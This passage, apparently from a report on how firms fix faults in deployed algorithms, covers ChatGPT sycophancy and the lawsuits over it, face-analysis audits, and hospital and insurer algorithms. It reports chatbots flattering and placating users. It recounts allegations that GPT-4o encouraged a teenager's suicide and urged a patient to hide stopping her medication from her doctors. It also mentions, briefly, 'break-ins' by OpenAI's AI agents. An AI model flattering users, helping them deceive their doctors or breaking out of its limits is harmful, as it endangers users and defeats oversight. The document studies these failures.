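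OpenAI has also made choices that probably reduced engagement somewhat. It added reminders to take breaks during long sessions, and alerts for parents whose children show signs of planning to harm themselves. It removed GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. In March 2026 it shelved "adult mode", its plan for erotic conversations. OpenAI has also accepted costly pauses in training, but those followed break-ins by its AI agents and were unrelated to flattery.

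These decisions suggest that a company will sometimes remove a fault that its users enjoy. They don't show that OpenAI would have acted without outside pressure, because families had been suing since August 2025. OpenAI also took about six months to remove GPT-4o after a safer replacement was ready.

### Sycophancy in more recent models

Most of the detailed evidence concerns GPT-4o and GPT-5, which are now old. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) offers a broader and more recent measurement. It repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. It then fitted a trend to each effect and called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained.

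Six of the 11 findings about sycophancy and deception had expired, including the finding that models abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it. But a related finding, that models give more praise to things they have been told the user likes, was one of only three out of 50 that had become stronger.

We would expect this difference if commercial incentives matter. A model that abandons correct answers is unreliable at work, and users can catch the error by checking. Praise for something a user already likes is pleasant, and there is often no correct answer to check it against. But two findings are too few to confirm this explanation, and other causes are possible. UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references* notes that the analysis is a blog post that has not been peer reviewed.

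Evidence on how models respond to factual challenges is also mixed. TechRadar's *I tried lying to ChatGPT and Gemini* cites a report by UNESCO and University College London, which found that many models can state the facts about climate change but quickly abandon them under pressure. The reporter used invented studies and a false claim to expertise to try to argue the free version of ChatGPT out of the scientific consensus. It conceded small points but kept to the science. When the reporter switched to emotional appeals, it apologised for being "too defensive" and reassured the reporter that the claims had merit. This was one informal test, but it shows that a model can keep to the facts when given false evidence and still placate a user who appeals to emotion.

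Personalisation may add to the problem. MIT LIDS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports that context from earlier interactions made four of the five models tested more agreeable, and that a short profile of the user in the model's memory had the largest effect. An evaluation that starts every conversation with a blank memory would miss this effect. Memory also makes a chatbot more convenient, so the deployer has a good commercial reason to expand it.

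These measurements do not cover OpenAI's newest models. TheZvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes Altman's November 2026 announcement of GPT-6.2, in which he promised more work on making the models "nice to work with". That could mean models that follow instructions better, or models that agree with users more. Users might reward both, so OpenAI would need a separate test for sycophancy to tell them apart.

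### The lawsuits

If users don't punish sycophancy, the remaining pressure to fix it has to come from *q* and *L*, the chance and size of a penalty. Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam took his own life that April. He had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, and they allege that the chatbot encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility and attributes any harm at least partly to his "misuse" of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. After the family sued, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

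Other families and users have since filed dozens of suits. One concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026, the day before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the app. Her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a schedule for stopping her medication and urged her to hide it from her doctors. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used a model it has since discontinued. No court has tested the allegations. If they are true, GPT-4o caused serious harm more than nine months after the rollback.

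On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main charge is making unfounded claims about safety. The states also allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to manipulate users, increase engagement and make people dependent. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. Many private cases against the company have joined a coordinated proceeding in California.

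OpenAI responded to the states' lawsuit by pointing to its protections for young users, including parental controls and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that it introduced in August 2026. It said that "no system can be perfect" but that it would keep working with experts on further safeguards, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

The remedies that courts order affect OpenAI's incentive to fix the model. A company can comply with an order against misleading safety claims by changing only the claims. But Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states also want courts to order changes to how ChatGPT operates and to make OpenAI hand over profits from young users who were harmed. Losing those profits would reduce what the company gains by leaving a fault in place.

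A similar legal strategy won the states $942m from Meta. Investors valued OpenAI at $500bn in late 2025, so an award of that size would be about 0.2% of its value, and the penalty alone might not outweigh a noticeable loss of growth. Dozens of private claims could add to the penalty if they succeed.

That depends partly on whether the law treats a chatbot as a product. Three suits in a Florida federal court concern a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University whose accused gunman had used ChatGPT. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* that OpenAI argued ChatGPT is not a product, let alone a defective one, and that the company isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information. The plaintiffs amended their complaints, and by 25 November OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss those as well (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting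 Claims Still Fail*). If courts agree that ChatGPT is not a product, *q* will fall for every claim that relies on product liability, including claims about sycophancy. The states' suits may be less exposed, because they rest largely on what OpenAI told consumers.

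## Face-analysis audits: the companies that were named improved

The fault in commercial face-analysis software was harder to see than ChatGPT's flattery of bad business ideas because it was a difference in error rates between groups of people. Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++, sold programmers access to software that analyzed photographs of faces and, among other things, classified each person as male or female. In 2017 two researchers found that all three products misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men. They published the error rates and named the companies, and all three released better versions.

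These companies were developers, and the firms that built the software into their products were the deployers. The person in the photograph was often not a customer of either. Amazon, which sold a similar product, said businesses mostly used guesses about gender to search photo catalogues. A wrong guess may do little harm there. The greater worry was that related faults might affect face recognition, which police use to identify suspects.

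### An average that hid the problem

Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), found the fault by accident while building an art installation that tracked people's heads, according to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*. The installation worked so poorly for darker-skinned users that a lighter-skinned teammate had to demonstrate it. Buolamwini then tried commercial programs on photographs of herself. Several found no face, and the rest got her gender wrong.

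Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, showed Congress that a Microsoft service had captioned a picture of Michelle Obama as a "young man". A single error like this is easy to dismiss as a fluke, and proving a pattern takes a test set with enough darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, built one from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the three darkest types as "darker". They ran the portraits through the three products in April and May 2017. The table shows the percentage of each group whose gender the software got wrong.

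| Group | Share of test set | Microsoft | Megvii | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Microsoft's software was right 93.7% of the time, but darker-skinned women accounted for roughly 70% of its mistakes. They made up 21.3% of the test set, and the software misclassified 20.8% of them, which contributed about 4.4 of the 6.3 percentage points of error. A customer who knew only the overall accuracy might reasonably have bought the software for use on anybody.

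The usual test sets would have hidden the problem even better. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. With the same error rates for each group as in the table, that mix would have lowered Microsoft's overall error to about 2.2% and IBM's to about 5.1%. Customers did not have even these averages, because none of the three companies reported results on existing gender benchmarks in their documentation.

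The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which could have produced the same pattern. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the 437 South African members, who included both lighter- and darker-skinned people and whose portraits were consistently good. Microsoft's software made no mistakes on the men or the lighter-skinned women in this group but got 23.8% of the darker-skinned women wrong, so photo quality could not fully explain the gap. The researchers added that skin colour might not be the whole cause either, because it may go along with facial shapes or styles of dress that were rare in the training data.

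### The second audit

The researchers followed a practice from computer security, where people who find a flaw warn the manufacturer before they tell the public. On 19 December 2017 they sent the paper, with the company names removed, to Microsoft, IBM and Megvii. The New York Times reported the results on 9 February 2018, and the published paper named all three. IBM released a new version 66 days after the warning, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190.

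Buolamwini and Raji (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on 21 August 2018, about 15 months after the original measurements. They also tested two products that the first audit had not covered: Amazon's Rekognition and that of Kairos, a small face-recognition company.

| Company | Named in first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, August 2018 | Error on everyone, 2017 | Same, August 2018 |
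|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |

The test set contained about 270 darker-skinned women. The number that Microsoft's software misclassified fell from about 56 to about 4, while Amazon's misclassified about 85. These differences are too large to be due to chance. IBM released its new version first but made the least progress, and its software still misclassified one in six darker-skinned women.

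### How close this comes to an experiment

Most companies that fix a failure leave no evidence of what they would have done if nobody had exposed it. In this case, researchers publicly named three of five companies that sold similar products, then later gave all five the same test on the same day. This is the closest of the seven cases to a controlled comparison. It was not a proper experiment, because the researchers did not choose at random which companies to name and did not measure all five beforehand.

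The most important gap is the lack of 2017 measurements for the companies that weren't named. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 50% in May 2017, it would have improved by almost 19 points by August 2018, slightly more than IBM did, without having been named. The audit shows that the unnamed companies were behind, but not that they had failed to improve. People often confuse the two. For example, according to lecture slides from Penn HCI, the companies that the researchers did not contact "did not" improve.

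The two groups also differed from the start. The researchers picked the original three partly for their market share and public demonstrations. They added Amazon after news that it was promoting face recognition to police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to *Gender Shades*. Kairos therefore knew about the problem, and its founder had written that it mattered to him personally as a member of a minority, yet the company's error rate was still 22.5%. This suggests that knowing about a problem does less to prompt a fix than being named, although a small company may also have lacked the data and staff to fix it quickly.

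IBM's account of its timing is the best evidence that publication was not the only cause of the improvement. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told MIT News in February 2018 that the company had been working on its new model for eight or nine months and that it "isn't specifically a response to her paper". If so, the work began around mid-2017, months before IBM received the results. Puri also said IBM had chosen to address Buolamwini's questions directly and had checked the model against her benchmark. Publication may therefore have changed what IBM measured and when it released the model, even if it did not start the project.

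Naming several rivals together probably added to the pressure, because each company that improved made the others look worse. Microsoft and Megvii released their new versions a day apart, which fits this explanation but could be coincidence. The simplest explanation is that naming the companies sped up the work and directed it towards the people the software served worst. We can't tell how much naming them contributed from three companies and no baseline for the other two.

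### Better on the test or better in use

A company can do well on a published test by preparing for it. The researchers had not given the portraits to any company before the second audit, which makes simple memorisation less likely. But the paper described the test set well enough for others to rebuild it from parliamentary websites, and IBM did so.

IBM's own figures show why an outsider needed to repeat the test. IBM reported that its rebuilt version had an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the 16.97% that the researchers found. IBM had counted only answers given with at least 99% confidence, whereas the researchers counted every answer. Buolamwini and Gebru had already found that IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. A strict threshold would therefore have excluded many of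 the hardest cases, and a customer who applied it would have received no answer where the software would otherwise have given a wrong one.

The researchers' measure left out faces that the software failed to detect, even though failed detection was the problem Buolamwini had first run into. As a result, software that became worse at detecting darker faces could have scored better on this test. The portraits were also easy to analyze because they were well lit and the people faced the camera. Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on everyday pictures, so a near-perfect score on the portraits is weak evidence that the software works well in a dim shop or on a street camera.

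The improvement did not necessarily spread to other tasks. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face-recognition algorithms, covering a majority of the industry. When the algorithms checked whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. The highest rates were often for African-American women. The tests show that unequal error rates persisted in the wider industry after the named companies had improved at guessing gender, though they do not show that those companies had failed to improve at recognition.

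The fix also created a new harm. Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019) describes a database of a million images that IBM released to help researchers study the diversity of human faces, after what the company called a "very fruitful relationship" with Buolamwini. IBM took the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and the people in them had not agreed to this use.

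### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the second audit as soon as it appeared in January 2019. In *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, called the research misleading. He argued that facial analysis, which guesses a person's gender, and facial recognition, which matches a face to an identity, use different technology and training data, so errors in one are not reliable evidence about the other. In *Note to Press* (2019), the technology think tank ITIF likewise accused journalists of confusing the two.

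They were right that a 31% error rate in guessing gender doesn't mean a 31% error rate in identifying suspects. But Amazon also sold the product for guessing gender, and the audit showed that it did this badly. According to Biometric Update, a trade news site, Buolamwini replied that every system that analyses faces needs testing for harmful bias. The NIST results later that year supported her concern about the industry in general, though they don't show how well Rekognition itself worked.

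Wood also objected that the researchers had not disclosed their confidence threshold, and said that police should use a threshold of 99%. But a sheriff's office in Washington County that used Rekognition said it neither set nor used one. A recommended threshold is a weak safeguard if the developer does not enforce it and the deployer ignores it.

His remaining objection, that the researchers had tested an old version, is harder to assess. He wrote that Amazon had made significant improvements in November 2018. Amazon tested the new version on 12,000 images of men and women from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference between the groups in how accurately it guessed gender. But Amazon sorted people by ethnicity, and Buolamwini and Gebru had chosen skin type because skin colour varies so much within an ethnic group. A sample of lighter-skinned African Americans could hide poor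 accuracy on darker skin. If Amazon was right, it had fixed the problem two months before the audit publicly named it, which would weaken the case that naming companies leads them to make corrections.

### What publication changed

Shavell pointed out that buyers can reward a safer product only if they can recognise it. *Gender Shades* made this possible for buyers of face-analysis software. It raised *M* in the decision rule by putting the companies at risk of losing customers and damaging their reputations. No lawsuit or fine appears to have played a part. The auditors did not need anyone's permission because any programmer could buy the products, whereas auditing a hospital risk score requires patient records.

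The other side of the rule was small. IBM's fix needed a new neural network and half a million images with a better balance of people, which is a modest *C* for a company of its size. *R* was probably zero or even negative, because the new versions were better products and gave no customer a reason to leave. Overall error fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points at the three companies, and accuracy did not fall for lighter-skinned men.

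Critics also asked the companies to stop selling face recognition to police, a much less convenient demand because it meant giving up revenue. This demand did not depend on error rates. *Amazon should halt use of facial recognition technology for policing* (Buolamwini, 2019) argues that such technology is open to abuse however accurate it becomes. That spring, at least 25 prominent AI researchers made the same demand of Amazon, citing bias against women and people of colour (Metz and Singer, *AI experts question Amazon’s facial-recognition technology*). In May, Buolamwini asked Congress for a moratorium on police use.

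Amazon did not suspend police use of its face recognition until June 2020, 17 months after its reply to the audit and during nationwide protests for racial equality. It said the suspension would last at least a year. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until Congress had regulated it. IBM left the market and shut down its service, so nobody can check whether its improvement lasted. Shareholders and civil-rights groups had cited *Gender Shades* in their campaigns, and the research helped make their case, but the companies acted only when public pressure had become far greater than an audit could produce by itself. Amazon still sells Rekognition, and as of July 2026 AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* still listed face search and comparison among its functions.

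## Two hospital algorithms whose errors nobody was measuring

Outsiders could not audit hospital software as easily as face analysis software. Two algorithms widely used in American hospitals had serious faults for years before researchers with the right patient records examined them. One was a risk score for choosing which patients would get extra care, and the other was an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In both cases a company developed the software, hospitals deployed it, and the patients it harmed mostly did not know it existed.

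### Spending as a measure of sickness

Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. This extra care is expensive, so hospitals use software to decide who would benefit most. Such tools score about 200 million people a year in the United States, by industry estimates.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used algorithms. It compared the risk scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital with their medical records from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile of risk. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, while White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than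 White patients with the same score, so they had to be sicker to be put forward.

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict how much each patient would cost the following year. Cost was a proxy for need, which looked sensible because sick people generally cost more, insurers already record the figures, and hospitals run these programmes partly to save money.

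Obermeyer and colleagues found that care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study was insured, so a lack of insurance can't explain the gap. The researchers suggest other causes, including poor transport, jobs that leave no time for appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

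### An accurate forecast of the wrong thing

The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. A developer who compared predicted costs with actual costs for each race would have found almost nothing wrong.

Suppose two patients compete for one place. The first has four chronic illnesses, sees doctors regularly and costs $3,000 per illness, or $12,000 in total. The second has five illnesses but can rarely get time off work for appointments, and costs $2,200 per illness, or $11,000 in total. A perfect cost forecast ranks the first patient higher, so the place goes to the person who is less sick. Since the forecast is already accurate, the second patient will rank first only if the model predicts something other than cost.

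To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients the hospital would put forward automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That simulation relied on the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no hospital knows in advance. The researchers therefore also trained three working models on the hospital's data, identical except for what they predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed above the 97th percentile.

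| What the model predicted | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of avoidable costs | Group's share of active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among the patients selected. The group selected this way accounted for less of the total spending than the group selected by predicted cost, but for almost the same share of avoidable costs, which come from emergency visits and hospital stays. An extra nurse might prevent those costs, so even a buyer interested only in saving money had little reason to prefer the old target.

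The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling anyone above the 55th percentile, which gave them a chance to correct for errors in the scores, but they made little difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have raised the share to 26.9%.

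### How far the repair got

Obermeyer and colleagues had no contact with the manufacturer until they finished their analysis. The company then repeated the analysis on its own data, covering about 3.7 million commercially insured patients, and found the same bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company kept the rest of the model but changed its target to an index combining predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

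This result comes from a test on the manufacturer's data. The company and the researchers, who were working unpaid, hoped to include the improvements in a future version. The paper appeared before any release, so it could not show whether hospitals installed the new version or chose different patients afterwards. SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, a set of slides about the study, gives the Black share of fast-tracked patients "today" as 18%. This repeats the study's original figure, so it does not show that the fix never reached hospitals. According to the slides, the product covers 70 million patients a year, so the lack of follow-up is a serious gap.

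The paper did not name the manufacturer, but New York's financial and health departments did. On 25 October 2019, the day the paper was published, they wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum had developed the software. They told the company to show that the product, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. They also called the results "unlawful in New York" whether or not anyone had intended them, as Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports. The company had begun work on a repair before the letter, without a public accusation or a legal threat.

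### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

Epic Systems makes the electronic medical records used for 54% of patients in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Early warning would help because sepsis kills quickly and doctors can easily mistake it for other conditions. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

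*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 27,697 patients who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Some coverage, including that of MedCity News (2021), took the result to mean that the model classified 63% of patients correctly, which is a different measure.

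Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays, and Wong, Otles and colleagues found that the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, but only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. Most high scores come long before or after the onset of sepsis, or in patients who never develop it. If staff responded to every one, they would have to make 109 evaluations to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

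Much of the gap between the two accuracy figures came from another proxy. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. The first version also used antibiotics as an input, so a prescription could raise a patient's score. That would make the model look accurate while adding nothing to what the doctor already suspected.

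In a later study at Michigan, the model identified high-risk patients correctly 87% of the time when researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*. The figure fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, when doctors most needed the warning.

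### Epic's reply

Epic said the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, it argued that their threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that each health system needs to set its own. It also said the model would have flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. But only about one in 38 stays with an alert involved such a patient.

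The argument about thresholds explains only some of these results. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms, but it could not lower the share of cases missed, which was 67%, and would probably raise it. It also could not change the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

Epic had a stronger argument when it objected, in correspondence quoted in the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, that the researchers had not calibrated the model for their own patients. Results did vary greatly between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the first version with AUCs from 0.47 (worse than chance) to 0.83. But if the model works in one hospital and fails in another, each hospital has to test it before trusting it, and Epic had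 sold it to hundreds of hospitals that might not run such tests.

The company also cited drops in deaths at hospitals, including a 4% reduction in sepsis mortality at Prisma Health in South Carolina. Deaths are the most important outcome, but a hospital that installs an alarm may also retrain staff or change its treatment rules, and we can't tell from a drop in deaths alone which of these helped.

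### The second version

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. As with IBM's face-analysis software, publication cannot have started the project. But the changes did answer the main criticisms. Epic adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. It also told hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it, which STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* called a major shift. Epic said that Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed the first version. Researchers published the definition in 2016, two years before Epic released that version.

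*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. To compare the old and new versions fairly, the researchers found the score at which each would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count |
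|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The new version did better at every site than the first, whose AUC on the same visits ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. It also kept most of its accuracy on predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, so Epic had largely fixed the fault that made the first version follow the doctors.

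The new version is still imprecise, and staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the following 12 hours. On Epic's advice, the researchers disregarded scores from the first hour of care if the patient had no blood count. This removed almost a third of Michigan's sepsis cases from the test, and the model would have given those patients no reliable warning. The study did not measure whether the new version saved lives. All four systems had trained the model locally, so the results do not show how it performs in a hospital that skips that step.

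Many hospitals have not installed the improved version. Epic reported that 95 health-care organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using it in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Epic had had the better model ready for three years, but each organisation had to decide to adopt it, whereas OpenAI could withdraw its ChatGPT update from every user in a day.

### Why nobody complained

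When an insurer cuts off a patient's cover, the patient finds out and can appeal. But no hospital writes to tell patients that software ranked them too low for a nurse's help. These patients carry on with their usual care, and if their diabetes gets worse, nobody has a reason to connect it with the software's score.

A missed sepsis case is almost as hard to recognise. Either a doctor spots the infection anyway, or the patient becomes very ill with a disease that often kills people, and in both cases the absence of an alert looks like normal care. False alarms were much more noticeable. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* reports that doctors tuned them out and some hospitals turned them off. But false alarms don't show staff that the software also misses two-thirds of cases. To find that out, someone has to count the sepsis patients it didn't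 flag.

Hospitals seldom did this counting, and the usual tests would not have exposed the bias in the risk score anyway. A model tested against the same proxy it was trained on will usually look fine, as with ChatGPT's approval ratings. The Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used risk algorithms, including the one that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, by how well they predicted cost. Epic likewise tested its first model against its own definition of sepsis.

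The researchers who found the faults had access to records that other outsiders lacked. Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, claims and medical records of the same patients, and the Michigan team worked at the hospital it studied. Most vendors' customers hold similar records, so they could in principle have found the same faults years earlier.

### What each fix cost, and who could demand it

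For the risk score, *C* in the decision rule was small because the company only had to choose a new target and retrain its existing model, with free help from the researchers. *R* was probably small too, because the new targets made little difference to the avoidable costs that a buyer could hope to save. The failure lasted because *M* and *q* were close to zero. Hospitals got the cost forecasts they had paid for, and the people the software harmed never entered the programme.

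Epic's fix was more expensive. The company spent about 18 months building a new kind of model and passed part of the cost to hospitals, which now had to supply data and train the model locally. Epic also had a commercial interest in wide adoption, which gave it little reason to warn hospitals that its algorithms might not work in their wards. A STAT investigation found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1m for adopting its predictive algorithms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*.

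Hospitals had more reason to demand a better sepsis alarm than a fairer risk score, because federal agencies judge them on their sepsis rates. Their bargaining power was limited, since few would replace their entire records system over one faulty alarm. But they could switch the alarm off or buy another company's. By May 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared at least one competing sepsis tool, made by Bayesian Health.

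Regulators have done little to make hospitals look for such faults. In 2021 MedCity News reported that the FDA had never reviewed many of the models hospitals used, which left hospitals to validate them. The FDA first cleared an AI sepsis tool in 2024, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. Transparency*, six years after Epic's went on the market. New York's insurance regulator issued guidance on AI in July 2024, but according to Gaul and Potesky's *What's In NYDFS Guidance On Use Of AI In Insurance* (2024), it covers underwriting and pricing, which do not include choosing patients for extra nursing.

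Whatever the rules require, health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues, who urge hospitals to test the new version on their own patients first. Their results show why national approval would be a poor substitute for local testing. A threshold of 37 caught 60% of sepsis cases at Emory, but Michigan had to set its threshold at 14 to catch the same share. A hospital that copied Emory's setting could miss most of its cases without anyone noticing.

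## UnitedHealth's tool for predicting nursing-home stays: errors that save the deployer money

Hospitals gained little from the errors in the risk score and the sepsis alarm, but an insurer that stops paying for a patient's care too early keeps money it owes. Patients' families have accused UnitedHealth Group of doing this with nH Predict, a program that estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital.

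The patients belonged to Medicare Advantage, the privately run plans within Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over. The government pays the insurer a set amount for each member, and the insurer keeps whatever it doesn't spend on care. According to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), in 2022 traditional Medicare paid about $14,650 for an average stay in a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that also provides therapy, and about $1,907 for 30 days of home visits. Insurers negotiate their own prices, but they probably also save a good deal when a patient recovers at home.

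### From forecast to cut-off

UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, the developer of nH Predict, for $2.5bn in 2020. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients to estimate the patient's needs, length of stay and discharge date. The Senate subcommittee obtained a forecast from 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, that predicted that a patient would spend 16.6 days in a nursing facility. The patient's lawyer said naviHealth ended cover on the 17th day.

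Even a forecast that is right on average can do harm if an insurer treats it as a limit. Suppose five similar patients need 9, 13, 17, 21 and 25 days of care, and the forecast for each is the average, 17 days. If the insurer stops paying after day 17, two patients lose a total of 12 days of care they needed. The two who recover sooner than forecast go home early, so the insurer doesn't pay for the days they don't use.

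Reporters at STAT, a health news site, interviewed staff who said that UnitedHealth used the tool in roughly this way. The complaint, which relies heavily on their articles, alleges that managers set a target of keeping nursing-facility stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined or fired employees who departed from the forecast. On a 17-day stay, 1% is about four hours. The complaint also says that employees refused to show patients their nH Predict reports because the information was proprietary.

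UnitedHealth denies these allegations. A spokesperson said in 2023 that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations" and serves as a guide to the help a patient may need, according to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025). In a statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the company said only medical directors make coverage decisions, following Medicare's criteria. Even if that is true, the tool could still have a great deal of influence, because a doctor may sign every denial while the staff who prepare the cases are under pressure to match the forecast.

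### Rising denials

The subcommittee's majority staff examined more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare (UnitedHealth's insurance arm), Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. They looked mainly at prior authorisation, in which the insurer must approve care before it will pay. The table shows the share of requests for post-hospital care that UnitedHealthcare initially denied.

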